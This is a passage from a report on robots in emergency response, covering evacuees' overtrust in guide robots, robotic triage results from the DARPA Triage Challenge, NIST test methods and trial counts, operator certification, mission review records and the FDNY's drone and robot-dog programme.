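Participants may also have trusted the university rather than the robot, assuming that researchers would not lead volunteers into danger. A later study by Weerawardhana and colleagues, summarised in *Taking a leap of faith* (Nichele, Weerawardhana and Lu, 2025), gives this some support. Most people in the study obeyed an unfamiliar robot in an emergency, and they were most persuaded by hearing that the person responsible for it had relevant expertise and a good reputation. They did not need assurance that the instruction itself was correct. Obeying a robot for this reason is no safer. A guide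 robot in a hotel would carry the name of the hotel or the fire service, and guests would probably trust it on that basis even if its map was out of date.

Participants may also have doubted that the danger was real, and someone who suspects a drill might follow a robot out of curiosity. But Georgia Tech Research Institute reports that in earlier simulations, without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. This suggests that realism, if anything, made people more willing to follow, although the simulations also differed from the experiment in the building in other ways. In *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, Wagner (2024) reports that his group's evacuation research has continued to find that people rely on robots when they should not. Some doubt will remain because nobody can run this experiment in a real fire.

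Each participant in the smoke experiment encountered the robot alone, but a hotel fire involves groups. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2019) reports that people in emergencies tend to form calm, orderly crowds and follow one another instead of panicking. A robot that convinces one guest may therefore lead everyone in the corridor, even if it is going the wrong way.

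Researchers have recently also studied how a guide robot should move. *Robot Guided Evacuation with Viewpoint Constraints* (2024) describes a method that balances progress towards the exit against staying where the evacuee can see the robot. Dimša and colleagues (2026) used simulations to compare a robot that always leads with one that adapts to the victim, going back to them when necessary. The adaptive robot brought more people out, but the researchers detected no increase in trust and no fall in deaths. Real evacuees may respond differently from simulated ones.

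### When a guide should stop giving directions

A crew can't count on evacuees to notice that a guide robot has failed. Telling them beforehand that it broke down doesn't seem to be enough, since most people who were told this in the smoke experiment still followed the robot. The robot has to stop giving directions as soon as they become unreliable. If it halts with its arms out and its lights on, it is still pointing somewhere, and people may wait beside it.

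A guide robot should give directions only while it can locate itself, has a recent view of the route, and can detect that the person is still behind it. If any of these conditions fails, it should turn off its arrows, move out of the way, tell people not to follow, and direct them to something they can check for themselves, such as an exit sign or a firefighter's voice. If the radio link works, the operator can speak through the robot and answer questions.

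The best available guidance on how to word instructions in an emergency comes from a 2023 survey by Nichele and colleagues of 26 British emergency professionals, 17 of them from fire and rescue services. The respondents wanted spoken messages to be short and to tell people what is happening around them as well as what to do. They wanted gestures, lights and tone of voice to reinforce the words. They thought autonomous systems could help with such communication, but worried about reliability, adaptability, cost, and who would be accountable for a wrong instruction.

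These are opinions from a small group of volunteers, and the survey didn't test any message on evacuees. The communication model that Nichele and colleagues built from the answers is also designed to make people comply quickly. That is right for a firefighter who knows the way out. But people already comply very readily with robots, so a more persuasive voice could do harm whenever the robot is wrong. The messages below are invented examples, meant to be equally clear in both cases.

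| Situation | What the robot does | What it says |
|---|---|---|
| It has just checked the route | Leads slowly and stays in view | "Fire service robot. Smoke on the front stairs. Follow me to the back stairs." |
| The person falls behind | Stops, then goes back | "I'm waiting for you. Come towards the light." |
| The route is blocked | Turns off its arrows and stops | "This way is blocked. Turn round and wait for my directions." |
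| It has lost its position | Turns off its arrows and moves to the wall | "I don't know the way. Don't follow me. Look for an exit sign." |
| A firefighter arrives | Moves aside and stops speaking | "Follow the firefighter." |

A robot's lights need more careful design for evacuees than for crews, because a firefighter can learn in training what a flashing amber light means, but a hotel guest may take any light as an invitation to come closer. People who are deaf or don't speak the language can follow only the robot's lights and gestures, so these must change clearly when the robot withdraws its directions. Robots also need to move aside, because several in one escape route can slow the people they are there to help. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) covers how groups of robots should yield to people during an evacuation.

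### Measuring injuries without touching anyone

Triage is the sorting of casualties by how urgently they need care. A medic does it by looking, talking and touching, but a robot usually has to manage from a metre or more away. Hughes, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models*, describe a system from the University of Pennsylvania in which a drone finds casualties from the air and wheeled robots then drive up to them. The ground robots estimate each sign separately:

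| Sign | How the robot estimates it | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing | A thermal camera detects warm breath at the nose and mouth, or radar measures the chest moving | The face is hidden, the air is close to body temperature, or the person moves during the radar reading |
| Heart rate | A camera detects slight colour changes in the skin as blood pulses, or radar picks up the heartbeat | No bare skin is visible, it is dark, or the person moves |
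| Bleeding and wounds | Software trained on pictures of staged injuries examines photographs from two angles | The picture is poor or the wound is unlike those in training |
| Responsiveness | The robot asks a question and software judges whether the answer makes sense; cameras check whether the eyes are open and the limbs move | The person can't hear, or speaks another language |

The thermal method agreed with a sensor strapped to the chest about 90% of the time when the air was at least 5°F (about 3°C) warmer or cooler than the breath and skin. Heart rate was much harder to measure. One neural network seemed to work well, and the team used it in its first competition, but then found that it tended to output 72 to 78 beats a minute whatever the true rate was. Its readings were often close because most volunteers had ordinary pulses, but it would have given a normal reading for a casualty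 whose heart was racing from blood loss.

The team used its own test pictures to compare three methods of assessing visible injuries. The best method for each sign was right 84% of the time on head wounds, 81% on whether the eyes were open and 75% on torso wounds. For severe bleeding, the best method was right only 50.5% of the time, about the same as tossing a coin. This is the system's most serious weakness, because severe bleeding can kill within minutes and a medic can often stop it.

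Wearable sensors could help assess casualties, but only those already wearing them, such as soldiers or firefighters. *ATRACT* (2026) combines drone video with wearable sensors and recognises people's actions with 85.7% accuracy. Recognising an action is easier than diagnosing an injury, and the researchers had no realistic sensor data from injured people, so they altered recordings to imitate it.

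### Filling in what the sensors miss

A robot often gets no reading because debris hides a leg or the casualty does not answer. In *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (2026), Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University and its partners used medical knowledge to fill these gaps. They asked three emergency medicine experts how often certain signs occur together and turned the answers into probabilities, such as 0.8 to 0.95 for "almost always". If the robot sees that a casualty has lost a leg but gets no reading on bleeding, the software treats severe bleeding as very likely.

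They tested this on 20 casualties, a mix of actors and mannequins, in the 2024 round of DARPA's Triage Challenge, a contest for robots that find and assess injured people. Each casualty had nine signs to assess, 180 in all.

| Result for 180 signs | Detectors alone | Detectors with medical rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 25 (14%) | 96 (53%) |
| Wrong | 30 (17%) | 75 (42%) |
| No answer | 125 (69%) | 9 (5%) |

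Correct answers nearly quadrupled, but wrong ones more than doubled. That result scores well in a contest, but a medic might prefer a blank to a wrong answer, because a blank shows that somebody still has to check the casualty. The screen should at least mark which findings the robot observed and which it inferred. The detectors had given no answer about head wounds for any casualty, yet the software was right about 15 of the 20. It probably got many of these right by assuming that a head was uninjured unless other signs suggested otherwise.

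The rules can also help when a detector is wrong, if the software allows for the detector's errors. Suppose a blood detector misses 30% of severe bleeding and raises a false alarm in 20% of other cases (invented numbers), and it reports no blood. For a casualty who has lost a leg, with a 90% chance of severe bleeding beforehand, the chance is still:

(0.9 × 0.3) ÷ (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.27 ÷ 0.35 = 77%

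If a casualty has no visible injury and the chance beforehand was 20%, the same report lowers it to 0.06 ÷ 0.70, or 9%. Rusiecki and colleagues tested a version that treated each detector's answer as direct evidence, and they suggest improving it later by including the detectors' confidence.

### The 2026 Triage Challenge

The DARPA Triage Challenge ended in November 2026 with finals at Disaster City, a training site in Texas. *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) describes a scenario in which a tornado had just struck an open-air market, leaving 54 casualties. Some lay in collapsed buildings, basements and cars, while others walked around asking for help. RoboScout, a University of Maryland team, won the $1.5 million grand prize with drones it had built and three four-legged Spot robots.

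In the deciding round, the robots started first and the medics followed five minutes later, after looking at what the robots had found (Pamplin, 2026, *DARPA Triage Challenge*). According to DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage*, half of the points depended on how quickly and accurately the robots located and classified casualties. Another 20% depended on the medics treating severely injured people in time, and 30% on choosing the right people to evacuate. Teams also earned a bonus if their robots ran autonomously for at least 60% of the run.

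In separate tests of the machines, a team called DART won the ones for finding casualties, rapid triage and assessing injuries, while RoboScout won only the one for vital signs, according to DARPA. However, RoboScout saved more simulated lives alongside the medics, and DART came second. RoboScout's reports may have been easier for the medics to use, but the championship was between only two teams, so chance may also have played a part.

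The rankings also changed with conditions. DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* shows that in the 2025 round, DART ranked first on a course with a crashed aircraft but fourth on a night-time ambush course. A fire service comparing such systems should therefore look at results from conditions like its own rather than at the overall winner.

Prizes rank the teams but don't show how often their robots were wrong, and an answer can count as correct without being very accurate. In the scoring that Pamplin describes, a heart rate had to be within 3 beats a minute of the true value, and a breathing rate within 5 breaths a minute. Healthy adults at rest take roughly 12 to 20 breaths a minute, so a robot that always answered 16 would be scored as correct for nearly all of them.

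The contest also had a section for software that uses records from real trauma patients to predict who will soon need a life-saving treatment. Pamplin reports the 2025 results for nine teams as "balanced accuracy", the average of the share of patients needing the treatment who were flagged and the share of patients not needing it who were not flagged. In predicting who would need bleeding control from vital signs alone, three teams passed 70% and none passed 80%. With full hospital records, one passed 80%.

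Even 80% accuracy would leave medics with a lot of checking. Suppose 10 of 100 patients need the treatment, and the software correctly classifies 80% of those who need it and 80% of those who don't. It would flag 8 patients who need the treatment and 18 who don't, and miss the other 2 who do. Medics would have to examine all 26 flagged patients to find the 8. The results could help them decide whom to examine first, but wouldn't be reliable enough to justify sending anyone away.

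### Who decides when not everyone can be helped

More accurate readings would not settle every decision about whom to evacuate first. Suppose the only free ambulance can take either a man with a grave head injury and a slim chance of survival, or two people who will probably live if they leave now. At a real incident, that decision also depends on how much weight to give a small chance of saving the person who is worst off. The contest had correct answers for evacuation because its organisers had set them in advance.

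Webb and Hunt want the robot to recognise a choice that depends on values and pass it to a human teammate. They doubt that anyone can program values into a robot well enough for high-risk work, because applying values to a particular case is a human responsibility. The values at stake also include those of people outside the crew, such as the command hierarchy and political decision-makers. If the robot decides alone, it is hard to say who should answer for the result.

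One objection to robots that ask medics questions is that people at a mass casualty incident have no attention to spare. Rusiecki and colleagues cite the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, when responders faced about 250 casualties within minutes. If each question took a medic 30 seconds, answering one about each of 54 casualties would take 27 minutes, during which the medic would treat nobody. This is a reason to let robots decide more by themselves, and Maryland Today reports that RoboScout's researchers expect future systems to make complex decisions based on injuries and available medical resources. Rusiecki and colleagues are more cautious and want such systems to aid human experts, not replace them. A separate DARPA programme, In the Moment, is studying whether people delegate high-stakes decisions more willingly to software that makes decisions the way they do.

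Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman explored the first approach for firefighting in 2024. In their design, the robot judges how morally sensitive each decision is, makes the ordinary ones and leaves the sensitive ones to a person. Five experts discussed how to tell whether the person is really in control. They thought a good outcome was not enough, and that the person's understanding of the situation and reasons for the decision also matter. This is useful for designing a test, but a discussion among five experts can't show how much time the handovers take or whether they lead to better decisions.

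The delay depends mostly on how many decisions the robot refers to the medics. If only six of the 54 casualties involve a real conflict, the questions take three minutes instead of 27. But the robot can recognise those six only if its readings are right. A robot that misses severe bleeding half the time will often fail to detect that two people urgently need the same medic. The University of Maryland's *Robot-Assisted Triage* says that robots miss unusual cases that were not in their training data, while people are good at recognising them. The medics therefore need to see the whole list of casualties, including those the robot has not asked about.

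Asking a person to approve a robot's recommendation also achieves little if the person just agrees. Everyone in the smoke experiment followed a robot under time pressure, and a medic may accept a recommendation just as readily when it comes with an "approve" button. Showing the medic the facts about both casualties before the recommendation might help, though it takes longer to read.

A service can reduce the problem by making as many decisions as it can before an incident. Its medical director can set rules for the routine sorting of casualties, which the robots can apply without human input. One named person who is not treating anyone should decide the remaining conflicts, and the robots should follow an agreed default if that person doesn't answer. For example, a robot leading a woman to an exit might detect a man lying in a side corridor. It could report his position, request a decision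 on whether to stop, and keep leading her out until it receives an answer. If she can reach the exit alone, the named person may send the robot to stay with the man.

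## Testing the team before use and reviewing it afterwards

A plan for what a robot should do when it finds a man in a side corridor works only if the robot detects him, its message gets through, and somebody answers in time. A fire service can test each of these before an emergency. It has to test its people as well as the robot, because a robot that does a task easily with the manufacturer's best operator may fail with the fire service's operators.

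### Standard test methods

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement institute, develops tests for response robots, and the standards organisation ASTM International publishes them. NIST's *Guide for Evaluating, Purchasing, and Training with Response Robots* describes three parts of a test. The apparatus is a cheap, repeatable copy of part of a real task, the procedure is a script for the operator, and the metric expresses the result as a number. NIST's *Ground Robot Tests* adds a fourth part, the fault condition, which defines what counts as a failure.

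Each test apparatus measures one ability. A staircase tests whether the robot can climb and then turn on the landing. Eye charts measure how small a detail the operator can read through the camera, first in office lighting and then in near darkness. Buyers match the size of the apparatus to the place where the robot will work, with 0.6 metres of clearance for homes and buses and 2.4 metres for car parks and roadsides. The operator cannot see or hear the robot directly during the test. A full evaluation uses 20 to 30 such tests and takes less than a week.

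A robot passes a test if it completes 10 repetitions without a fault. If it has a fault, it can still pass by continuing to 20 repetitions with at most 1 fault in total, or to 30 with at most 3. NIST usually aims for 80% reliability with 80% confidence, which means that a robot with a true failure rate of one in five should have no more than a 20% chance of passing. Under this rule, such a robot has an 11% chance of completing the first 10 repetitions without a fault (0.8^10), and the two later stages raise its total chance of passing to 19.5%, just under the limit.

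The guide includes a sample form with fictional results for a robot on a 45-degree staircase. One track comes off on the seventh repetition, the robot flips over on the thirteenth, and its camera falls off on the twenty-eighth. The robot passes with these three faults in 30 repetitions, which is a modest standard for an emergency.

Developers may also repeat a test as often as they like and withhold the results of failed attempts. NIST makes repeat attempts harder by requiring all 30 repetitions each time. Even so, the robot that fails one time in five has a 29% chance of passing at least once in two attempts, and 38% in three. A buyer should check the attempt number, which is recorded on the form. If the developer has abstained from a test that matters for the service's work, NIST advises treating the robot as having failed.

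The tests also leave out much of what decides a real mission:

- An expert chosen by the developer operates the robot, so the result shows the best that anyone can expect from it.
- The terrain is deliberately abstract, and operators may practise on it. NIST states that the tests are "not intended to surprise anybody".
- For robots with some autonomy, the tests record what share of the time the operator spends interacting with the robot. That is a rough measure of workload, and it doesn't show whether the operator relied on the robot at the right moments.
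- Nobody is giving orders over the radio, and there are no casualties or other crews nearby.

Some newer tests cover part of this. The University of Massachusetts Lowell developed 20 methods for testing drones in tunnels and cramped buildings, including tests of autonomy, trust and situation awareness. *DECISIVE Benchmarking Data Report* (2022) gives the results of more than 230 tests on eight drones. It lists the best drones for each applicable method, which helps a buyer choose between models but doesn't show that the best one is good enough.

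When the robot arrives, the service can have the developer's expert repeat the tests that guided the purchase. NIST suggests the delivered robot should reach at least 80% of its original score. It also wants the whole test suite repeated after any change to the robot's configuration. A software update can matter as much as a new set of tracks for a robot that drives itself, so the service should treat it as a configuration change.

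### How many trials are enough

Suppose a service wants to know how often its robot reports an occupied room as empty. If the robot fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without any failure is (1 − p)^n. The service can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p once this chance has fallen to 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate of 5%, this is −2.996 ÷ −0.0513 = 58.4, so the service needs 59 trials without a failure. The table is based on ten minutes per trial.

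| Trials without a failure | Failure rate that is still possible (95% confidence) | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1 h 40 min |
| 20 | 14% | 3 h 20 min |
| 30 | 10% | 5 h |
| 59 | 5% | about 10 h |
| 299 | 1% | about 50 h |

A robot that fails one time in ten would still complete twenty trials without a failure 12% of the time, so twenty clean trials at a demonstration are weak evidence that it is reliable. The mine rescuer who refused to accept a 1% failure rate would have to watch trials for more than a week to be reasonably sure that a robot fails less often than that.

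If a failure occurs, the crew can't leave it out and stop at 59 trials. Showing that the failure rate is below 5% takes 93 trials with one failure and 124 with two. The crew should write down what counts as a failure before the trials start, because people easily find reasons afterwards why a failure was not the robot's fault.

Making test runs independent is harder than completing the required number. If all the runs take place in one building, the robot encounters the same floors, doors and radio dead spots each time, and the operator gradually learns the layout. Suppose that glass walls disrupt the robot's laser readings and that one building in five has them (an invented figure). A crew that tests in a building without glass may record 59 runs without a failure, and the robot will still fail at one real incident in five.

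Spreading test runs across different buildings and conditions gives better evidence. If a crew does ten runs in each of six buildings and all 60 go well, it has good evidence about random faults, such as a loose cable. But for faults that depend on the building, it has only six trials, which are consistent with a failure rate as high as 39%. Few services can find 59 buildings, but a service can vary the conditions between runs by moving partitions, wetting the floor, adding smoke, hanging up plastic sheets and changing operators.

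Counting only the best run is a worse flaw in a test than having too few runs. *Flexible Disaster Response of Tomorrow* (2019) describes an evaluation of CENTAURO, a robot whose operator controls it partly through an exoskeleton. The team allowed up to three runs at each task and rated only the best. This was reasonable for a prototype whose parts had never all worked together before, and the exoskeleton broke during one task. But a robot that succeeds half of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in three runs, so a success recorded this way shows that the robot can do the task but gives little evidence of how often it will.

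### A nuclear disaster exercise in Germany

A robot can pass 30 short tests and still exhaust its operator in an hour-long mission. In *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response*, Chiou, Epsimos and colleagues (2022) describe a five-day exercise in which they trained as robot operators with KHG, the German nuclear industry's emergency organisation. They worked in a control room on a truck and drove Telemax, a robot with an arm, flippers and four cameras. A second operator drove a small robot that followed and filmed Telemax from outside.

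The trainees first drove the robot around in the open and then did a warm-up mission. They steered it out of a crowded warehouse and into a dark tent, where they used its arm to stack six small wooden pieces into a slide and let a steel ball roll down the slide.

The main mission imitated a contaminated room in a nuclear plant. The operator had to hook a wire loop over a door handle and pull the door open by moving the arm and reversing the robot at the same time. The door opened onto a steep ramp. Inside, the operator had to find an object the size of an AA battery, take the lid off a shielded container, put the object in, close the container, drive the robot out and shut the door behind it.

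Three trainees did this mission, with runs averaging about 65 minutes. Two of them needed help from a team member standing near the robot as a safety spotter, who had to talk them through getting it out. Nobody could stand there in a contaminated room, so a service running such an exercise should record these runs as failures, even if the robot comes out undamaged.

Chiou and colleagues identify two demands that made performance worse. Operators had to make out the scene in poor light, through cameras with a narrow view and a delayed picture of varying quality. At the same time, they had to carry out the task itself, which was demanding, particularly when they steered an arm with many joints by hand. As they tired, they made more and more unnecessary movements, which took extra time and tired them further.

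A better screen would solve only half the problem, because the operator would still have to control every joint. The researchers advise introducing variable autonomy gradually, for example by having the robot help with driving through safe areas or grasping objects. Professional operators at KHG told them they also wanted a careful, gradual introduction.

The exercise doesn't show that this would work. KHG's robots had no autonomous functions, so nobody could test any. The researchers also relied on notes, photographs and conversations to avoid disturbing the exercise, and some of them develop variable autonomy. But a service can easily test their advice by running the same course by teleoperation first, then adding one function at a time and keeping it only if the operator finishes with less help or fewer faults than before.

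### Results from simulators

Exercises with real robots are expensive, so services and researchers often use simulators instead. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (Dallas, Getachew and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people behave the same way in a simulator as in the real world. Twenty-eight people protected computer servers in two campus buildings from "hackers" and overheating. Patrolling robots watched the server rooms and sent alerts to a phone. Half the participants walked through the real buildings, and the other half moved through an on-screen copy at their own measured walking speed. Everyone did three 15-minute rounds.

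The two groups did not differ significantly in performance, trust scores or situation awareness. But what they did and said was quite different:

| | Real buildings | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Stayed mostly in the monitoring room | Patrolled between the server rooms |
| View of the robots | Tools, such as cameras or pagers | Assistants or teammates |
| Basis of trust | The robots' physical presence and what people could check themselves | Whether alerts were accurate and on time |
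| Higher demand in the last round | Physical | Mental |

With only 14 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences, so similar scores don't prove that the two settings are equivalent. Dallas and colleagues call simulation a "high-fidelity proxy" for performance, a stronger claim than their data support. They also cite a 2013 experiment by Horsch and colleagues that found no significant difference in awareness when people did the same search and rescue tasks in both settings.

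The differences in behaviour matter more for a fire service. If people in a simulator accept alerts they would check at a real scene, the service may set its checking rules too loosely or too strictly. Awareness also predicted performance in the simulation but not in the real buildings, possibly because success there depended more on how long people took to walk to a room. Training that raises awareness in a simulator may therefore help less at a real incident.

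Results from the simulated searches and games in earlier experiments may not hold for real robots. When Chiou's group moved its switching software from a simulated maze to a real robot, the software no longer had a clear advantage. A simulator is useful for practising button sequences, radio messages and faults too dangerous to stage. Afterwards, the crew should repeat a sample of those exercises with the real robot, wearing full protective equipment.

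### Training and certifying operators

A licence to fly a drone is weak evidence of flying skill. NIST's *Measuring and Comparing Response Robot Capabilities and Remote Operator Proficiency* (2020) notes that the FAA's Part 107 test for American drone pilots is written and has no practical part. The National Fire Protection Association's standard for public safety drones, NFPA 2400, partly fills this gap with ten flight tests, which NIST developed to measure both the drone and its pilot.

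In these tests, the pilot flies to set positions and points the camera into buckets with a ring painted on the bottom. The whole ring is visible only if the drone is in the right place at the right angle. NIST's *Test Methods for Evaluating Aerial Drones* (2023) gives five points for a complete ring and one for a partial ring, so the maximum score for 20 buckets is 100. A trial usually lasts five minutes and ends at once if the drone touches anything.

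Ground robot operators take about ten short tests. Their score is the rate at which they complete tasks, as a percentage of the rate achieved by the developer's expert. If the expert completes 20 tasks in ten minutes and a firefighter completes 11, the firefighter scores 55%. NIST suggests calling operators novices below 40%, proficient from 40% and experts from 80%, so a proficient operator can be working at less than half the speed of the developer's expert. In NIST's example data from bomb squads, military teams averaged 66% and civilian teams 55%.

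Each organisation sets its own pass mark. This is sensible, since flying a drone above an open field takes less skill than flying one in a stairwell. But two "certified" pilots from neighbouring services may have very different abilities. At a training event in New York in 2025, officials told Newsday that there was no national standard for emergency agencies.

The New York fire department and NIST held the "Train the Trainer" event together to bring agencies closer to one standard. *FDNY and NIST host ‘Train the Trainer’ event* (Fire and Safety Journal Americas, 2025) describes a three-day course for people who would train their own colleagues, which began with hands-on practice with drones and ground robots. The participants came from the police, the transport authority, the county sheriff's office and small departments such as Mineola and Syosset. These agencies may have to work together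 at a large incident, so it helps if their operators have learned the same tests.

Other courses train proctors, the people who set up the tests and score them. DRONERESPONDERS offers such courses for 12 to 20 people, with three to five test lanes (*NIST Standard Test Methods*). Saidi (2026) reports in *The NIST Measurement Science for Robotics and Autonomous Systems (MSRAS) Program* that by June 2026 there were more than 1,000 proctors, and organisations had used the NIST tests to certify thousands of drone pilots. These figures show how widely services use the tests, but they don't show whether certified pilots make fewer mistakes at real incidents. Saidi still lists poor retention of skills and a lack of measurable training among the field's problems.

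Because the skill fades quickly, a certificate needs an expiry date. A service can find a suitable validity period by testing operators every month at first and measuring how fast scores fall among those who haven't practised.

The scores mainly measure steering. An operator whose robot drives itself needs other skills too, and a service can add a test for each:

- **Taking over:** The examiner times how quickly the operator understands the situation after an unannounced takeover request.
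- **Leaving the robot alone:** The operator watches ten recorded situations, only some of which need a person, and decides when to step in. Confidence is no substitute for this test, since the novices in Jiang and colleagues' experiment felt about as sure of themselves as the experts.
- **Checking alarms:** The operator sorts true detections from false ones while answering the radio.

### Reviewing a mission

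A review can find out why something went wrong only if the crew has kept the right records. In its robot tests, NIST films four views at once: the robot from two angles, the operator's screen and the operator's hands. Since all four run on the same clock, reviewers can see what the operator did and what the robot did in response. Novices benefit particularly, because their impression of a mistake from the screen alone is usually wrong. At a real incident nobody will film the robot from outside, but a crew can keep most of the other records:

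| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Who had control, second by second, and at which level of autonomy | Was a person or the software driving? |
| Commands sent, and commands the robot received | Did the robot do what the operator told it to do? |
| A recording of the operator's screen | What could the operator know at the time? |
| Alerts and takeover requests, with the time of each response | Did the request come early enough, and was it clear? |
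| Radio traffic | What else was the operator doing, and what did the commander hear? |
| Position, sensor readings, battery and link quality | Was the robot still able to work safely by itself? |
| Software version, settings and repairs | Was this the same robot that the crew had tested? |

The robot should store its own log and also send a short version over the link, so that there is still a record if the crew has to leave the robot behind.

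The following invented case shows why one record is not enough. A robot hits a door frame, and the log shows that the operator was steering. That looks like operator error, but the other records add to it:

1. At 14:02:10, the robot finds a doorway too narrow for its software and requests a takeover, but keeps rolling slowly.
2. At 14:02:13, the message "Manual control required" appears on the operator's screen.
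3. At 14:02:18, the operator finishes a radio call, and takes control one second later.
4. At 14:02:20, the operator pushes the joystick forward.
5. At 14:02:22, the robot hits the frame.

The request gave no reason and took three seconds to arrive, and the operator moved off without checking the map. The main problem was the handover. More steering practice would do little to prevent another bad handover, but having the robot stop when it asks for help and give the reason probably would prevent one. Inaccurate clocks could also mislead the review. If the radio recorder ran ten seconds slow, the call would seem to have ended before the robot asked for help, and the operator would appear to have ignored the message.

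In general, a reviewer can sort failures by asking what each side knew and did:

| What the records show | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The robot received a correct command and did something else, or reported something false | Robot error |
| The screen showed the right information in good time, and the operator gave a harmful command | Operator error |
| Control had just changed, and whoever took over lacked time or information | Bad handover |
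| The command or the picture arrived late or not at all | Link failure |
| Everyone followed the plan, and it still went wrong | Bad plan |

Many failures have more than one cause. Reviewers know how the mission ended, which makes mistakes look more obvious than they were. To check whether the operator was at fault, the crew can show the screen recording to several other trained operators, stop it just before the mistake, and ask what they would do. If most of them would do what the operator did, the problem lies in the screen or the training rather than in one person.

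The operator's own account is also useful. Frering and colleagues plan to combine performance data with video that operators and researchers review after the mission. Memory fades and people defend their decisions, so operators should give their account soon after the mission, before hearing anyone else's explanation. In NIST's tests, the administrator and the operator check the record together right after each trial and both initial it.

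Over several months, the crew should track a few measures:

- faults and near misses per hour of operation
- missed people and false alarms, counted separately
- the time from a takeover request until the operator knows the situation
- the time from a detection until someone has checked it
- the share of interventions that turned out to be unnecessary
- each operator's latest test score

Small changes in these numbers are weak evidence of real change. If a robot had a fault in 4 of its first 20 missions and in 2 of the next 20, it may not have improved. If its fault rate stayed at 20%, a crew would still see two or fewer faults in about one in five sets of 20 missions. Near misses are more frequent than accidents, so counting them shows a real change sooner.

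### Readiness checklist

A service should go through this list separately for each task, because a team may be ready to photograph damaged walls long before it is ready to search a smoky building. Legal approval of the robot doesn't replace any of these checks. After a major change to the robot, its software or the crew, the service should repeat the checks affected by the change.

| What must be true | Evidence needed | Not enough by itself |
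|---|---|---|
| The robot is reliable at this task | Enough trials for the failure rate the service can accept, such as 59 without a failure for 5%, in varied conditions | A demonstration, or the best of three runs |
| The robot is the one that passed | The same software, sensors and settings as in the tests | The same model name |
| It finds people | Trials in rooms whose contents only the examiner knows, with misses and false alarms counted separately | A single accuracy figure |
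| The service's own operators can use it | Recent scores on the real robot, compared with the expert's | The manufacturer's results, or a written licence |
| Operators can take over in time | Unannounced requests while they are busy, judged by the slowest responses | The average time of an operator who is waiting for the request |
| The robot fails safely | The crew has cut the link, blocked a sensor and pressed the stop button in each kind of place where it will work | A description in the manual |
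| The team can last a whole mission | A full-length exercise in protective equipment, with radio traffic and no help from anyone beside the robot | A series of ten-minute tests |
| Simulator training carries over | The same tasks repeated with the real robot | A high score in the simulator |
| The commander knows the robot's limits | The commander can say what "nothing detected" means and when the crew would not send the robot | Attendance at a briefing |
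| The crew can learn from a failure | Someone who was not there can reconstruct a fault from an exercise using the records | A folder of unread logs |

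## Fitting robots into the fire and rescue service

A robot that passes every check on that list helps in an emergency only if somebody brings it, orders it in and looks at what it finds. New York's fire department shows how much this matters. Its drone crew goes to more than three fires a day, while its two robot dogs had worked at only one emergency by February 2026.

### New York's robotics unit

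The Fire Department of the City of New York (FDNY) has spent 14 years building its programme, according to Firehouse. IoT World Today's *Spot the Firefighter* reports that the department bought ground robots in 2014 to detect hazardous materials but found them too cumbersome.

FDNY had more success with drones. ASIS International's *Flying Over Fire* (2018) reports that the department began flying missions in March 2017, after a six-month pilot phase, and by December had flown at 26 fires with three drones. A thin cable tethered each drone to a power supply, so it could stay up as long as the commander needed it. At the first fire, in the Bronx, the roof was starting to fail. The incident commander, Dan Donoghue, told FDNY that he had great radio reports, "but that's only verbal", and that the pictures helped him decide how to fight the fire and keep his crews safe.

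The unit now responds to about 1,200 to 1,300 fires a year, according to Innovate Energy Now's *FDNY's Robotics Program*. That figure counts responses, so it may include fires where no drone flew. An officer, a pilot and an observer staff the unit's pickup truck around the clock (Petrillo, *Drone Special Ops Units Popping Up in Fire Departments Around the Country*). They go to every fire that reaches a second alarm, the point at which the department sends more crews, and to any other incident where the commander requests them, according to testimony in citymeetings.nyc's *Use of drones in FDNY search and rescue operations* (2024). The second-alarm rule probably explains much of the growth, because nobody at a large fire has to remember to request the drones.

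The video goes to the incident commander and to senior officers elsewhere. Newsday quotes the fire commissioner as saying that all levels of command can assess it in real time. At the scene, the unit's officer interprets the pictures for the commander. The drawback of a large audience is that everyone watching may want to direct the camera. Mike Leo, who runs the unit, recalled that the mayor once started talking to a pilot during a mission. The unit tries to keep officials away from its pilots.

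The department's experience with its robot dogs has been very different. It bought two in 2022 for $75,000 each, and added equipment brought the cost of each to about $250,000, according to The New York Times' *Robot Dog’s Work in Garage Collapse Should Quiet Critics, Adams Suggests* (2023). They are used mainly for hazardous materials work. On 18 April 2023, a parking garage collapsed in Lower Manhattan and killed one person. The robotics team happened to be training in a nearby high-rise and arrived in about 15 minutes, just as commanders were pulling responders out of the unstable building. The team itself suggested sending in a dog, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2023). The team also flew three drones, two of them inside the building.

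City officials said the robot dog's thermal camera had shown that nobody else was trapped. A video clip shows the dog toppling over soon after it reached a rubble pile, and the fire commissioner said it was not made for rubble. Nobody can establish how much the dog added to the search, because drones searched the same building and the dog's own video was not recorded.

WABC's *How FDNY is using robots in firefighting* (2026) reported on 5 February 2026 that this was still the dogs' only emergency. Five weeks later, McNabb reported that a robot dog had helped at the steam leak near Grand Central Station, but didn't say when. The leak may have happened between the two reports, or WABC may not have counted it as an emergency. Either way, the dogs have been used only once or twice in about four years. The department bought them partly for a terror attack on the subway, so rare use doesn't make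 the purchase a mistake, but it does leave the crew with hardly any experience of how the dogs behave at a real incident.

### Los Angeles and Oswego County

Los Angeles already had a drone programme when it added a firefighting ground robot. FireRescue1's *From Paris to Los Angeles* reports that the city's fire chief saw a robot help at the Notre-Dame fire in 2019 and asked for one. Donations covered the full $272,000 cost of the RS3, a tracked water-cannon robot that an operator drives remotely.

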